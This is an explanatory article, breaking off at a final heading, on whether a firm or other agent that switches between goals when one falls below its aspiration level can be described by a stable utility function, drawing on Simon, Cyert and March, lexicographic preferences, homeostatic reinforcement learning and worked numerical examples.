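# Whether an agent that switches between goals when one falls short can have a stable utility function

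## How goal switching works and what a stable utility function would require

A utility function gives every outcome a number, so that an agent always chooses the outcome with the higher number. An agent with several goals can have a utility function if it weighs them together. For example, a firm that cares about profit and market share will give up some of one if it gets enough of the other in return. Many organisations seem instead to set a target for each goal, deal with whichever goal has fallen below its target, and leave the others alone until one of those falls short. It is disputed whether an agent like that has a utility function at all, and whether it has the same one from month to month.

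### Conflict that a firm never settles

The classic account of goal switching comes from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), in which Richard Cyert and James March tried to predict prices, output and resource use from how firms actually make decisions. They saw a large firm as a coalition of managers, shareholders, workers, suppliers and others, who have different interests and bargain over the firm's goals. They named five goals that firms generally have: production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. These goals conflict. For example, a sales department wants full warehouses so that no customer has to wait, while a finance department sees the same stock as idle money.

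Cyert and March's firm never decides how much money a day's faster delivery is worth, whereas a textbook firm would settle this once. Instead, it lives with goals it has not reconciled, which Cyert and March called quasi-resolution of conflict. Gaba and Joseph (2023), in *Content and process*, a review of research on conflict in organisations, list the ways a firm can do this. One is to split decisions up, so that each department solves its own problem according to its own goal. Gaba and Joseph trace this idea, called local rationality, to Herbert Simon's work of 1947, in which the hierarchy of authority deals with any conflict that remains between departments. Slack, meaning resources beyond what the firm needs, also helps. With enough spare cash, sales can have its stock and finance can still report an acceptable profit.

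The remaining method is sequential attention, which means working on one goal at a time instead of weighing them all together. The firm builds up stock when customers complain about late deliveries, then runs it down half a year later when the complaint is about costs. Nobody has to set an exchange rate between the two goals, because the two demands never come up at the same time.

There may be good reasons to switch between goals. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that a manager who must maximise several things at once has no reasoned way to decide anything. Yet firms commonly track fifty or sixty top-level measures, according to a 2002 survey by Marshall Meyer. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) discusses both observations and uses computer simulations to examine how having many goals affects an organisation. When the goals were only weakly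 correlated, the simulated managers could not find changes that improved all of them, so they changed nothing. Performance recovered when managers concentrated on a single goal, even if that goal varied over time. The simulation assumes that managers cannot combine many goals in their heads, so it explains why taking goals in turn may help such managers, but it does not show how many real managers have this limitation.

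### Where the targets come from

The target in this theory is an aspiration level, the level below which the agent treats a goal as a problem. Simon introduced the idea to the theory of choice in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He started from the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has a "well-organized and stable system of preferences" and the computing skill to find the best option available. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations, or could do them, when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a procedure that requires less computation, later called satisficing. The agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that is satisfactory.

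Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as the acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both acceptable, though the seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may never face that choice, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. He added that dividing offers into acceptable and unacceptable can roughly approximate a finer scale on which extra money matters less and less. In an appendix, he showed that for a seller who knows how likely each offer is on each day, the best acceptance price equals the amount the seller can expect to receive by holding out. A seller without that knowledge starts high and adjusts as offers come in. So an agent that uses a threshold may well be maximising something, or coming close to it.

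Having several goals makes the matter harder because they may have no common unit, as when a person compares two jobs by salary, climate and prestige. Simon therefore gave each goal *i* its own aspiration level *k<sub>i</sub>* and counted an outcome as satisfactory only if *V<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *k<sub>i</sub>* for all *i*, where *V<sub>i</sub>* is the outcome's value on goal *i*. High pay does not make up for a climate below its aspiration level. Ethiraj and Levinthal regard this as an underappreciated part of his theory, since later writers often treat satisficing as a threshold on a single scale.

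Cyert and March also use the aspiration level as a trigger for search. As *Structuring the situation* (Greve, 2023) describes it, when performance on one goal drops below its aspiration level, the firm starts looking for something to change. It searches first close to the problem and to what it already does, then more widely if it finds nothing. It stops at the first alternative that looks good enough.

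### A firm with two goals

Suppose a firm has two goals, profit and market share, with an aspiration level of 10 points for each. Its position at any moment is the pair (profit, market share). At (9, 7) both goals fall short. At (10, 9) only market share falls short. At (10, 10) both goals are met, so the firm has no problem to work on.

Sequential attention leaves open which goal the firm takes up when both fall short. Here are three simple ways to fill the gap:

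- **Fixed-order rule:** attend to the highest-priority goal that is below its aspiration level. In this firm, profit has priority.
- **Worst-first rule:** attend to the goal that is furthest below its aspiration level.
- **Until-met rule:** stay with the attended goal until it reaches its aspiration level, then turn to another that is below its own.

| Rule | Goal attended to at (9, 7) | Goal attended to at (10, 9) |
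|---|---|---|
| Fixed-order | Profit, which has priority and is short by 1 | Share, because profit has reached 10 |
| Worst-first | Share, short by 3 against 1 for profit | Share, the only goal that is short |
| Until-met | Whichever goal the firm was already working on | Share, whichever goal the firm was working on before |

An observer who saw the firm only at (10, 9) could not tell which rule it follows. The rules diverge at (9, 7), where the firm's action under the until-met rule depends on its past as well as its position.

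The rules also differ in how much the firm must know. Under the fixed-order rule, the firm only needs to know whether each goal is above or below its threshold. To follow the worst-first rule, it must compare a shortfall of 3 points of market share with a shortfall of 1 point of profit, which requires a common scale. That scale is already part of what a utility function would supply.

What happens next depends on how work on one goal affects the other. If each period's work adds one point to the attended goal and leaves the other unchanged, the firm goes from (9, 7) to (10, 10) in four periods under any of the rules, and only the order of the steps differs.

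Now suppose the goals conflict. The firm gains share by cutting prices and gains profit by raising them. The two levels always add up to 16, so each point gained on one goal is lost on the other, and the firm can never have 10 of both. Under the fixed-order rule, it raises prices at (9, 7) and reaches (10, 6), where share is short, so it cuts prices and returns to (9, 7). Under the worst-first rule, it hovers around (8, 8), where the shortfalls are equal. The until-met rule produces the widest swing, from (10, 6) to (6, 10) and back. The firm passes through (9, 7) in both directions, cutting prices on the way to (6, 10) and raising them on the way back.

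This is a small example of quasi-resolution of conflict. Slack worth 4 points would stop the switching by covering the gap between 16 and 20. Lower targets would also stop it, and Simon expected aspiration levels to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find.

### Preference, utility and "stable"

An agent prefers outcome A to outcome B if it would choose A when it can have either. It is indifferent if it would as readily take one as the other. Its preferences are complete if, for every pair of outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is easy to confuse with being unable to compare two outcomes, but a small bonus can distinguish them. A job-seeker who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever comes with an extra ten dollars. One who cannot weigh the higher salary of one job against the better climate of the other still cannot choose when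 ten dollars is added to either.

An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it considers A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it also considers A at least as good as C.

A utility representation is a function *u* that matches these preferences, so that *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B, and the two are equal exactly when it is indifferent. For a finite list of outcomes, completeness and transitivity are sufficient for such a function to exist. One way to build it is to score each outcome by the number of outcomes on the list, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If the agent prefers A to B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as. A's score also counts A itself, which B's does not, so A scores higher. No utility function can represent a cycle in which the agent prefers A to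 B, B to C and C to A, because *u*(A) would have to be greater than itself. Infinite sets of outcomes, and choices between gambles, require further conditions.

The definition concerns what the agent chooses and does not require it to calculate anything. It also puts few restrictions on the function's shape. Simon's rule for several goals, for example, can be represented by a function that assigns 1 to every position where both goals are at 10 or more and 0 to every other position. This function is crude, because it treats (9, 7) and (10, 9) as equally bad, but it stays the same as long as the aspiration levels do. Satisficing alone therefore doesn't prevent a utility representation, though switching between goals might.

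A stable utility function is a single function that holds at every date and every position the agent might be in. Without this requirement, the claim that an agent has a utility function would be close to empty, since one could always say that the firm maximised profit in March and market share in April. Suppose the firm follows the fixed-order rule and uses local evaluation, judging an offer only by its effect on the goal it is attending to. It must choose between plan X, which would put its profit and market share at (12, 8), and plan Y, which would put them at (8, 11). If the firm starts at (9, 7), it is attending to profit and picks X. If it starts at (10, 9), it is attending to share and picks Y. To account for both choices, a single function of the final position would have to rank X above Y and Y above X.

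A defender of the utility description can answer that X reached from (9, 7) and X reached from (10, 9) are different outcomes and may have different utilities. Much of the dispute is over whether that answer is legitimate.

### Directing effort and judging offers

The reversal between X and Y depends on local evaluation, and an agent can switch its attention between goals without evaluating plans locally. Suppose the same firm keeps the fixed-order rule for its daily work but compares plans by the sum of profit and market share. X totals 20 and Y totals 19, so the firm picks X from either position. Its staff may work on profit in the spring and market share in the summer, but one fixed utility function still describes every plan the firm accepts. Similarly, a family may spend Saturday repairing a leaking roof because it is their most urgent problem, but they would not trade their car for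 a new gutter.

An attention rule may thus determine only what the agent works on, or it may also determine which offers the agent accepts. Both versions have a basis in the literature on firms. Greve reports that in March and Simon's 1958 theory, a decision-maker looks for an alternative that meets the minimum on all relevant criteria. If this is combined with Cyert and March's alarm, a shortfall on one goal starts the search, and the search ends only when an alternative meets the minimum on every goal. Suppose the firm is at (10, 9), is working on share, and first finds a price cut that would take it to (7, 12). Under local evaluation, it accepts the price cut. If it checks every goal, it rejects the price cut because profit would fall to 7, and keeps searching until it finds, say, a product redesign that leads to (10, 10). Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulated managers who take one goal at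 a time are closer to local evaluation, since the current goal guides which option they choose.

However, a manager who considers every goal may still have incomplete preferences. A manager who accepts only changes that improve all goals at once cannot rank X and Y, because each plan is better on one goal. Ranking them requires weights or some other way of trading off the goals, and Simon thought that people in general do not have a set of weights.

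Choosing what to work on is also hard to separate from choosing between offers when the work has side effects. In the firm whose goals conflict, working on share at (9, 7) means cutting prices and moving to (8, 8), so deciding what to work on is already a choice between positions. The firm that moves back and forth between (9, 7) and (10, 6) has chosen each over the other. An attention rule is purely a schedule only if the work doesn't affect the other goals, or if the agent checks how much the work will harm them before it acts.

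### Representation, exploitation and selection

An agent of this kind raises three separate questions. The first, representation, is whether one fixed function can describe all its choices, and how much detail the descriptions of outcomes may include to make that possible. The second, exploitation, is more practical: whether a trader who knows the attention rule might be able to lead the agent through a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts willingly but that leave it worse off than when it began. An agent without a stable utility function could still be safe from this, for instance because it checks each offer against every goal. The third, selection, is whether competition would remove such agents, which depends on their rivals as well as on their own mistakes. A firm that loses a little with every switch can survive for a long time among firms that lose as much.

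## The case that one utility function lies behind the switching

A driver who wants to get home safely accelerates on an open road and brakes at a red light, without any change in what she wants. Similarly, a firm that works on profit in March and market share in April may have one fixed objective that requires different work in different circumstances.

### The smallest shortfall

One simple utility function fits the worst-first rule:

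*u*(*x*) = min<sub>*i*</sub> (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *k<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the level of goal *i* and *k<sub>i</sub>* is its aspiration level, so the utility of a position depends only on the goal that is doing worst relative to its aspiration level. The firm with aspiration levels of 10 for both goals has a utility of −3 at (9, 7), because share is 3 points short. Another point of profit would leave its utility unchanged. Only work on share raises the firm's utility, and the rule prescribes that work.

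If each period's work adds one point to the attended goal and leaves the other alone, utility never falls on the way to (10, 10):

| Period | Position, worst-first | *u* | Position, fixed-order | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (9, 7) | −3 | (9, 7) | −3 |
| 1 | (9, 8) | −2 | (10, 7) | −3 |
| 2 | (9, 9) | −1 | (10, 8) | −2 |
| 3 | (10, 9) | −1 | (10, 9) | −1 |
| 4 | (10, 10) | 0 | (10, 10) | 0 |

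The worst-first firm gains utility sooner, but the fixed-order firm gains it too. When work has no side effects, almost any function that increases with both goals will fit almost any order of work.

The two rules lead to different positions when the goals conflict. If profit and share always add up to 16, *u* is highest at (8, 8), where it equals −2. From (9, 7), the worst-first firm moves there in one step, while the fixed-order firm moves to (10, 6), where *u* is −4. But the worst-first rule doesn't maximise *u* exactly. A firm that moves in whole points can't stay at (8, 8), because both goals are still short and the rule requires it to work on one of them. It drops to −3 for one period and then returns, whereas a firm that maximised *u* would stay at (8, 8). The drop shrinks as the steps get smaller.

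The function is continuous. If no goal's score changes by more than a tenth of a point, neither does utility. The function also stays the same from month to month, as long as the aspiration levels do. The firm's work can still change abruptly, because the best goal to work on switches where the two shortfalls are equal.

The function also ranks plans that the firm isn't working towards. In the earlier example, plans X (12, 8) and Y (8, 11) both have a utility of −2, so the firm is indifferent between them. A stricter ranking called leximin would break the tie by comparing the better-placed goals.

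### Targets that move while preferences stay fixed

Aspiration levels often change, and a fixed utility function can itself require them to. In *Utility–Probability Duality*, Abbas and Matheson consider a decision-maker with an ordinary utility function for money, scaled from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. They define a gamble's aspiration equivalent as the target whose chance of being beaten equals the gamble's expected utility.

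In one example, a gamble pays between $0 and $200, with amounts near $100 the most likely, and the decision-maker dislikes risk. The gamble's expected utility is about 0.9, so its target is set at about $45, which it has roughly a 90% chance of beating. A different gamble would have a different target, but a manager who always picks the gamble most likely to beat its own target will also pick the one with the highest expected utility.

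A boss could use this to delegate decisions. If she resets the target whenever the gambles change, a manager who cares only about hitting targets will choose as she would. But the argument covers only a single goal, measured in money, and its targets depend on the options available now. It doesn't explain targets that change with a firm's past results.

### Helping the weakest so that all survive

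The smallest-shortfall function is limited as evidence because it was built to fit the rule. It would be more convincing if the worst-first rule turned out to be the best way to pursue an objective that someone might have independently. Mathematicians have found problems of this kind.

*The Advantage of Capitalism vs. Socialism Depends on the Criterion* (McKean and Shepp, 2005) compares two tax policies, one that gives tax breaks to richer companies and one that gives them to weaker companies to keep them in business. McKean and Shepp could analyze only two companies, and found that the better policy depends on the criterion. *Ruin probability in a two-dimensional model with correlated Brownian motions* (Grandits and Klein, 2020) restates the problem for two insurance companies. Each company's wealth varies randomly around an upward trend, and a company goes bankrupt when its wealth reaches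 zero. The companies can pay each other, which shifts some of the upward trend from one to the other.

To maximise the probability that both companies survive forever, the best policy is to give the weaker company as much support as possible until the two are level, however large the gap between them. Grandits and Klein proved that this holds whether the companies' fortunes move independently, together or in opposite directions.

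A made-up example shows how a different criterion can favour the richer company. Suppose one company has 4 points of wealth, the other has 1, and a government can add 2 points to either. A recession then takes either 2 points from each company or 5 points from each, with equal probability.

- If the government helps the weaker company, they have 4 and 3. Both survive a mild recession and neither survives a severe one.
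- If it helps the richer company, they have 6 and 1. The richer one survives either recession and the weaker one survives neither.

A government that wants both companies to survive should help the weaker one, which gives it an even chance instead of none. If it wants at least one to survive, it should help the richer one, which makes that certain. Survival may not be the objective, though. Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximises its discounted dividends will eventually go bankrupt with probability 1, as Ernst, Imerman and colleagues (2014) report in *A martingale approach to the question of fiscal stimulus*.

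For the criterion that both survive, the utility function is known exactly. When the companies' fortunes are independent, the combined upward trend is 1 and neither company's trend can go below zero, McKean and Shepp's formula for the probability that both survive, as Grandits and Klein give it, is

*V*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − e<sup>−2*m*</sup> − 2*m*e<sup>−(*x* + *y*)</sup>

where *x* and *y* are the companies' wealth and *m* is the smaller of the two. With wealth of 1 and 3, the probability is about 83%. One more unit for the weaker company would raise it to about 95%, while one more unit for the richer would raise it only to about 85%. All the support therefore goes to the weaker company.

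However, *V* also depends on the richer company's wealth. Suppose someone offers to change the companies' wealth from 1 and 3 to 0.9 and 10. The probability of survival would rise from 82.8% to 83.5%, so a planner who maximises *V* would accept, even though the weaker company becomes poorer. A planner who used the smallest-shortfall function would refuse. Both planners support the weaker company at every moment, so an observer who saw only their support payments could not tell which function each one used.

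Tang and Tsai (2015), in *Optimal Surviving Strategy for Drifted Brownian Motions with Absorption*, extended the idea to large numbers. They studied a problem posed by the mathematician David Aldous in 2002. In it, *K* random walkers start at a height of 1, and any walker that touches zero is permanently removed. At each moment, a planner divides one unit of upward push among the walkers, aiming for as many as possible to survive forever. Without any push, every walker would eventually touch zero.

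Tang and Tsai proved that, as *K* grows, no strategy can do appreciably better than (4/√π)√*K* survivors, or about 2.26√*K*, and that the planner reaches this number by always giving the whole push to the lowest surviving walker, however it breaks ties. For 10,000 walkers, that means roughly 226 survivors, though another strategy might do slightly better because the theorem concerns the limit of large *K*. Most of the losses come early, when too many walkers are near zero for the push to save them. Once fewer walkers remain, the push is enough to carry them away from zero.

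In this problem, the push keeps moving from one walker to another, but the objective is always the number of survivors. A firm might be in a similar position if low profit and low market share could each put it out of business. The comparison requires fairly special conditions: the walkers are equally volatile, they all fail at the same level, and the planner can see where each one is.

### Circumstances that change what a goal is worth

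Some switches follow events outside the agent. An umbrella is worth more in the rain than in the sun, and someone who buys one when it starts to rain hasn't changed her tastes. Economists describe such cases with state-dependent utility, a utility function whose values for outcomes depend on the circumstances in which they are received. Ordinary expected utility weights the utility of each outcome by the probability *p*(*s*) of the state *s* in which it occurs:

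∑<sub>*s*</sub> *p*(*s*) *u*(*x<sub>s</sub>*)

The state-dependent version replaces *u*(*x<sub>s</sub>*) with *u*(*x<sub>s</sub>*, *s*). The function now takes both an outcome and a state, and it stays fixed while the state changes.

Suppose banks tighten credit and the firm picks plan X, which has the higher profit. Later credit eases, a rival enters the market, and the firm picks plan Y, which has the higher market share. A utility function of the plans alone can't represent both choices, but a state-dependent one can, because X can have a different utility in a credit squeeze than it has against a new rival.

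This flexibility makes it harder to work out what an agent believes. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than if it stays dry may think rain is more likely, or may value the prize more when it rains. If she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely but values money twice as much in the rain, she will make the same bets as someone who values money equally in both but thinks rain has a probability of two thirds. In their survey *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, Drèze and Rustichini conclude that choices alone do not reveal probabilities in such cases, and they suggest using hypothetical preferences. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) used them in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*. Their axioms require a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have if the states had given hypothetical probabilities.

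In these examples, nature or other people determine the state. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which Leonard Savage set out in 1954, usually assumes this. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that Savage's framework makes sense only if the agent's choices don't affect the probabilities of the states. Baccelli asks what happens when they do, a situation economists call moral hazard. His example is a manager who bets on whether one of her employees will be promoted and can decide the promotion herself.

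Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni developed theories for agents who can influence which state occurs. Karni, unlike Drèze, assumes that an observer can see the actions these agents take to do so. Baccelli shows that even Savage's framework can accommodate a simple form of influence, in which the manager values each bet at the highest expected utility she could get from it by acting in her own interest. A single utility function still underlies her bets, but Baccelli gets this result by assuming that her utility for money does not depend on the state.

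The firm's own position is harder to treat as a state than credit conditions or a new rival. When the firm turns from profit to share because profit has just reached 10, nothing outside it has changed. If its position counts as a state, each trade changes the state, and with it the firm's standard for judging the next trade. A trader can then change the state by making an offer that the firm accepts, such as a move from (9, 7) to (10, 9), whereas someone selling umbrellas can't make it rain. Another worry is that, with enough freedom to define states, one could give any behaviour a utility function. State-dependent utility therefore explains switches that follow outside events well, but switches that follow the agent's own progress need a different account.

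### Reward as movement towards a set point

Animals offer such an account. A hungry animal finds food more rewarding than a full one does, and its own eating is what changes its state. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, explain this with a function that stays the same as the animal eats. They treat the animal's internal state *H* as a list of levels, such as glucose and body temperature, each with an ideal level or set point. The animal's drive *D* measures how far its state is from the set points:

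*D*(*H*) = (∑<sub>*i*</sub> |*h<sub>i</sub>*\* − *h<sub>i</sub>*|<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>1/*m*</sup>

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the current level, *h<sub>i</sub>*\* is the set point, and *n* and *m* control the shape of the function. The reward for any change is the fall in drive it causes, *D*(before) − *D*(after). So the same food can be rewarding to a hungry animal and unpleasant to a full one.

When *n* is greater than *m* and both are above 1, an urgent need also makes other rewards less valuable. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Applied to the firm, the same mathematics produces something close to sequential attention. With *n* = 4, *m* = 2 and set points of 10, a point of profit brings a reward of 3 when profit is 8 and share is 10. If share is 7 instead, a point of profit brings only about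 0.8, while a point of share brings about 4.2. The firm seems to lose much of its interest in profit when share falls, although the function *D* stays the same.

Suppose the firm has a simpler drive function, the sum of the squared shortfalls (*n* = 2 and *m* = 1). It moves from (10, 9) to (7, 10), then to (10, 8), then back to (10, 9).

| Move | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
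| (10, 9) to (7, 10) | 1 | 9 | −8 |
| (7, 10) to (10, 8) | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| (10, 8) to (10, 9) | 4 | 1 | +3 |

The rewards add up to zero, as they must for any loop and any drive function. The drive after each move is also the drive before the next, so every value cancels except the first and the last, which are equal.

This gives a test for whether an agent's rewards come from a single function of position. If they do, the rewards around every closed loop sum to zero. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can construct such a function by scoring each position by the total reward along a route from a fixed starting position. Every route to a position gives the same score, because adding the same return path to any of these routes makes a loop that sums to zero.

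A firm that uses local evaluation fails this test. At (10, 9) it attends to share and sees a gain of 1 in moving to (7, 10). There it attends to profit and sees a gain of 3 in moving to (10, 8). It then attends to share again and sees a gain of 1 in moving back to (10, 9). The firm counts a total gain of 5, even though it is back where it started.

The test applies to rewards that count equally whenever they arrive. Keramati and Gutkin in fact need animals to discount future rewards. Without discounting, only the first and last positions matter, and an animal would have no reason to prefer a quick return to health over a long and dangerous detour. They proved that with a discount factor γ below 1, for paths that end at the set point,

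total discounted reward = *D*(start) − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive.

An animal that maximises discounted reward therefore also minimises its discounted deviations. Its objective is still fixed, but it now covers the whole path, and the order of events matters. With γ = 0.9, the loop from (10, 9) has a discounted value of about −1.1. Starting from (7, 10), the same loop has a value of about +1.2, because the improvements come first. The firm would still do better to stop at (10, 9) after two moves, which gives a value of 7.7.

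An agent that minimises future deviations from its targets should sometimes act before any deviation occurs. Keramati and Gutkin point to an experiment on rats that received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue but no ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. An agent that responded only after a goal fell below its target would not do this, so the result favours a fixed objective, at least for body temperature in rats. A firm would show the same pattern if its managers worked on market share while it was still on target because they expected it to fall.

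The theory assumes that the set points stay fixed. Keramati and Gutkin list this among its limitations and suggest that set points that adapt to experience might explain drug addiction and obesity. The theory also covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily need, which leaves out company and novelty.

### Agents that judge offers by another standard

The case for a single utility function is strong for an agent that judges offers by the same function that directs its effort, but it doesn't extend to every agent that switches. Suppose the firm follows the worst-first rule, is at (9, 7), and receives an offer that would take it to (5, 8). It accepts under local evaluation, because share rises from 7 to 8. But its utility falls from −3 to −5 under the smallest-shortfall function, and its drive rises from 10 to 29 under the sum of squared shortfalls. A firm that decided by either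 function would refuse the offer.

The argument for a single utility function does not cover the fixed-order firm with conflicting goals, even if nobody makes it an offer, because no function of position can rise both when the firm moves from (9, 7) to (10, 6) and when it moves back.

Records of how a firm spends its time may not be enough to tell what it is maximising. At (9, 7), a worst-first firm works on market share whether it maximises the smallest-shortfall function or looks only at share. The two kinds of firm respond differently when offered a gain in share for a large loss of profit.

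## The case for a ranking by priority with targets

A firm that follows the fixed-order rule turns to market share only when profit has reached its target. Perhaps it cares about profit first, so that no amount of market share makes up for a shortfall in profit. Economists call such a preference a lexicographic ranking, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only for words with the same first letter. On this view the firm's preferences are stable, but a single number for each outcome may not be enough to express them.

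### Priority without targets

In the plain form of the ranking, the firm compares two positions on profit and looks at share only if their profits are equal. It prefers (9.1, 0) to (9, 100), and (9, 8) to (9, 7).

These preferences are complete and transitive. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) proves this for any ordered list of criteria, as long as each criterion is complete and transitive. To see why transitivity holds, suppose the firm considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C. The three options tie on every criterion before the first one that separates A from B or B from C. On that criterion, A does at least as well as B and B at least as well as C, and at least one comparison is strict, so A beats C. If no criterion separates them, all three are equally good.

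For a finite list of outcomes, that would guarantee a utility function. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that it doesn't when both goals vary continuously. Suppose some function *u* represents the firm's preferences, and take any profit level *p*. The firm prefers (*p*, 1) to (*p*, 0), so there is a gap between *u*(*p*, 0) and *u*(*p*, 1). At any higher profit level *q*, the firm prefers even (*q*, 0) to (*p*, 1), so the gap for *q* lies entirely above the gap for *p*. Each profit level therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap.

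Each gap contains at least one fraction, such as 3/7. Fractions are countable, meaning they can all be put in a numbered list. Profit levels are not countable, because no numbered list can include every real number between 9 and 10. The gaps would need more fractions than exist, so there is no such function.

The argument fails if profit comes in whole points. With share between 0 and 10, the function *u* = profit + share/11 then represents the ranking, because the whole range of share is worth less than one point of profit. Real accounts also have a smallest unit, so such a function always exists for them. But the weight on share must shrink as the accounts become finer. If the firm measures profit in hundredths of a point, for example, a point of share must be worth less than a thousandth of a point of profit.

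Another response is to let utility be a list of numbers, as the economist John Chipman proposed in 1960. Mandler points out that the plain ranking then needs only two utility functions, one for profit and one for share, which the firm consults in that order.

### Adding a target

A firm with plain lexicographic preferences would almost never work on share, since it could usually find a little more profit somewhere. A target solves this problem. Suppose share counts only once profit has reached 10, and profit beyond 10 counts for nothing:

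*u* = profit, if profit is below 10

*u* = 10 + share (counted up to 10), if profit is 10 or more

| Position (profit, share) | *u* |
|---|---|
| (8, 11), plan Y | 8 |
| (9, 7) | 9 |
| (9.99, 9) | 9.99 |
| (10, 9) | 19 |
| (12, 8), plan X | 18 |
| (10, 10) | 20 |

This is an ordinary real-valued function, and it leads the firm to work on the same goal as the fixed-order rule would. At (9, 7) only profit raises utility, and at (10, 9) only share does. The function also lets the firm judge plans consistently. The firm picks X over Y from either position, whereas a firm using local evaluation would switch its choice.

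The function jumps at the target. With a share of 9, utility rises from 9.99 to 19 when profit rises by a hundredth of a point. The size of the jump depends on the firm's existing share, because all of it starts to count at once.

Debreu's argument doesn't apply here, because share makes no difference below the target. The positions (9, 0) and (9, 1) have the same utility, so there is no gap between them. From 10 upwards, all profit levels count as equal and need only one gap. But a sensible firm stuck at a profit of 9 would presumably still take more share if it were free. Letting share break ties below the target is a small change, but every profit level under 10 then needs its own gap again, so no utility function can represent the firm's preferences.

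The firm could use even cruder targets, asking only whether profit is at least 10 and then whether share is at least 10. The answers sort positions into four classes, and a function that gives 2 points for meeting the first target and 1 for meeting the second ranks them correctly. Mandler shows that such yes/no criteria are an efficient way to make decisions, because an agent can distinguish *n* classes with about log<sub>2</sub> *n* questions. Ten questions are enough for 1,024 classes, so an agent that checks a short list of targets may have quite detailed preferences.

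The priority ranking and the fixed-order rule lead to different behaviour when the goals conflict. When profit and share always add up to 16, the fixed-order firm keeps moving between (9, 7) and (10, 6). A firm that maximised *u* would stay at (10, 6), because a price cut would reduce its utility from 16 to 9. The ranking therefore explains why a firm would protect profit while it pursues share, but not the back-and-forth that Cyert and March described.

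### Encarnación's firm and Moldau's

José Encarnación, an economist at the University of the Philippines, published a model of the firm with ranked goals in 1964. He believed that people pursue a hierarchy of goals rather than maximise one all-purpose utility. Fabella and de Dios (2001) recall in their memorial essay, *Jose Encarnación*, that the idea seemed almost intuitive to him but got a lukewarm reception for most of his career. They apply the idea to badly paid academics, who do the minimum required teaching and research and then earn as much as they can outside the university.

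William Baumol's 1958 theory of large companies has the same structure. Baumol's managers try to maximise sales revenue, provided that profit is high enough to satisfy shareholders. In Moldau's *A Theory of the Firm Allowing for Multiple Objectives* (2002), such a firm first finds the plan with the highest profit. If even that plan misses the profit target, the firm adopts it. Otherwise, the firm chooses the plan with the most revenue among those that meet the target, and uses profit to break any tie. The priority ranking therefore identifies a best plan even in a bad year, when a firm that treated the target as a strict requirement would have no acceptable plan.

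In *The Lexicographic Consumer Theory* (1981), Encarnación found that some standard results about consumers still have counterparts when preferences are lexicographic. These results include the Slutsky equation, which splits the effect of a price change into a part due to substitution between goods and a part due to the change in what the consumer can afford. His finding answers, for consumers, the objection that ranked goals seem too rigid to produce the ordinary responses to prices that economists observe.

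Moldau objects to a different feature of Encarnación's model. In it, a goal stops being decisive only when it is completely satisfied, so the order of goals changes abruptly at the target. Moldau lets the order vary gradually. His basic notion is the importance of a goal at a given alternative, which falls as the alternative satisfies the goal better. He makes five assumptions:

- Completeness: the firm can compare the importance of any goal at any alternative with the importance of any other goal at any other alternative.
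- Transitivity: these comparisons are consistent with each other.
- Continuity within each goal: small changes in an alternative do not cause jumps in how it ranks on that goal.
- Continuity between goals: for any two goals, the importance of one at a given alternative is either matched by the other at some alternative, or always above it, or always below it.
- Convexity: if one alternative is at least as good as another for some goal, a mixture of the two is at least as good as the worse one.

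To turn these comparisons into an overall ranking, Moldau borrows the leximin rule from Amartya Sen's work on social choice, where it compares societies by their worst-off member, then by the next worst-off, and so on. Between two plans, Moldau's firm prefers the one whose most pressing goal is less pressing. If those goals tie, it compares the second most pressing goals.

In the two-goal firm, a goal's importance could be its distance below target. The smallest-shortfall function ranks plans X (12, 8) and Y (8, 11) equally, because each leaves one goal 2 points below target. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of X, whose better-placed goal is 2 points above target, compared with 1 point above for Y.

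| Choice | Profit first, with a target of 10 | Leximin |
|---|---|---|
| X (12, 8) or Y (8, 11) | X | X |
| (10, 5) or (9, 9) | (10, 5) | (9, 9) |
| Any position with a total of 16 | (10, 6) | (8, 8) |
| Any position with a total of 18 | (10, 8) | (9, 9) |

When lower costs raise the available total from 16 to 18, the leximin firm settles for a profit of 9 instead of 8. Its preferences have not changed, but an observer might conclude that its aspiration level has risen. Moldau suggests that aspiration levels may be unnecessary when the order of goals is continuous, because the level the firm settles for follows from its preferences and opportunities. If the firm instead has a fixed target, changing the target changes the firm's preferences.

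Moldau's ranking, like the worst-first rule, needs a common scale for shortfalls, while Encarnación's doesn't. But Moldau's ranking needs no exchange rate between goals, because a large gain on the less pressing goal never makes up for a small loss on the most pressing one.

Leximin has no real-valued utility function when the goals are continuous. The firm prefers (5, 9) to (5, 8) and has the same kind of preference at every level of the worse goal, so Debreu's argument applies. However, Moldau reports from his earlier work that the same demand function can fit either an ordinary utility function or a ranking with a continuous order of goals. It may therefore be impossible to tell from what an agent buys at different prices which kind of preferences it has.

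### Does satisficing require several goals?

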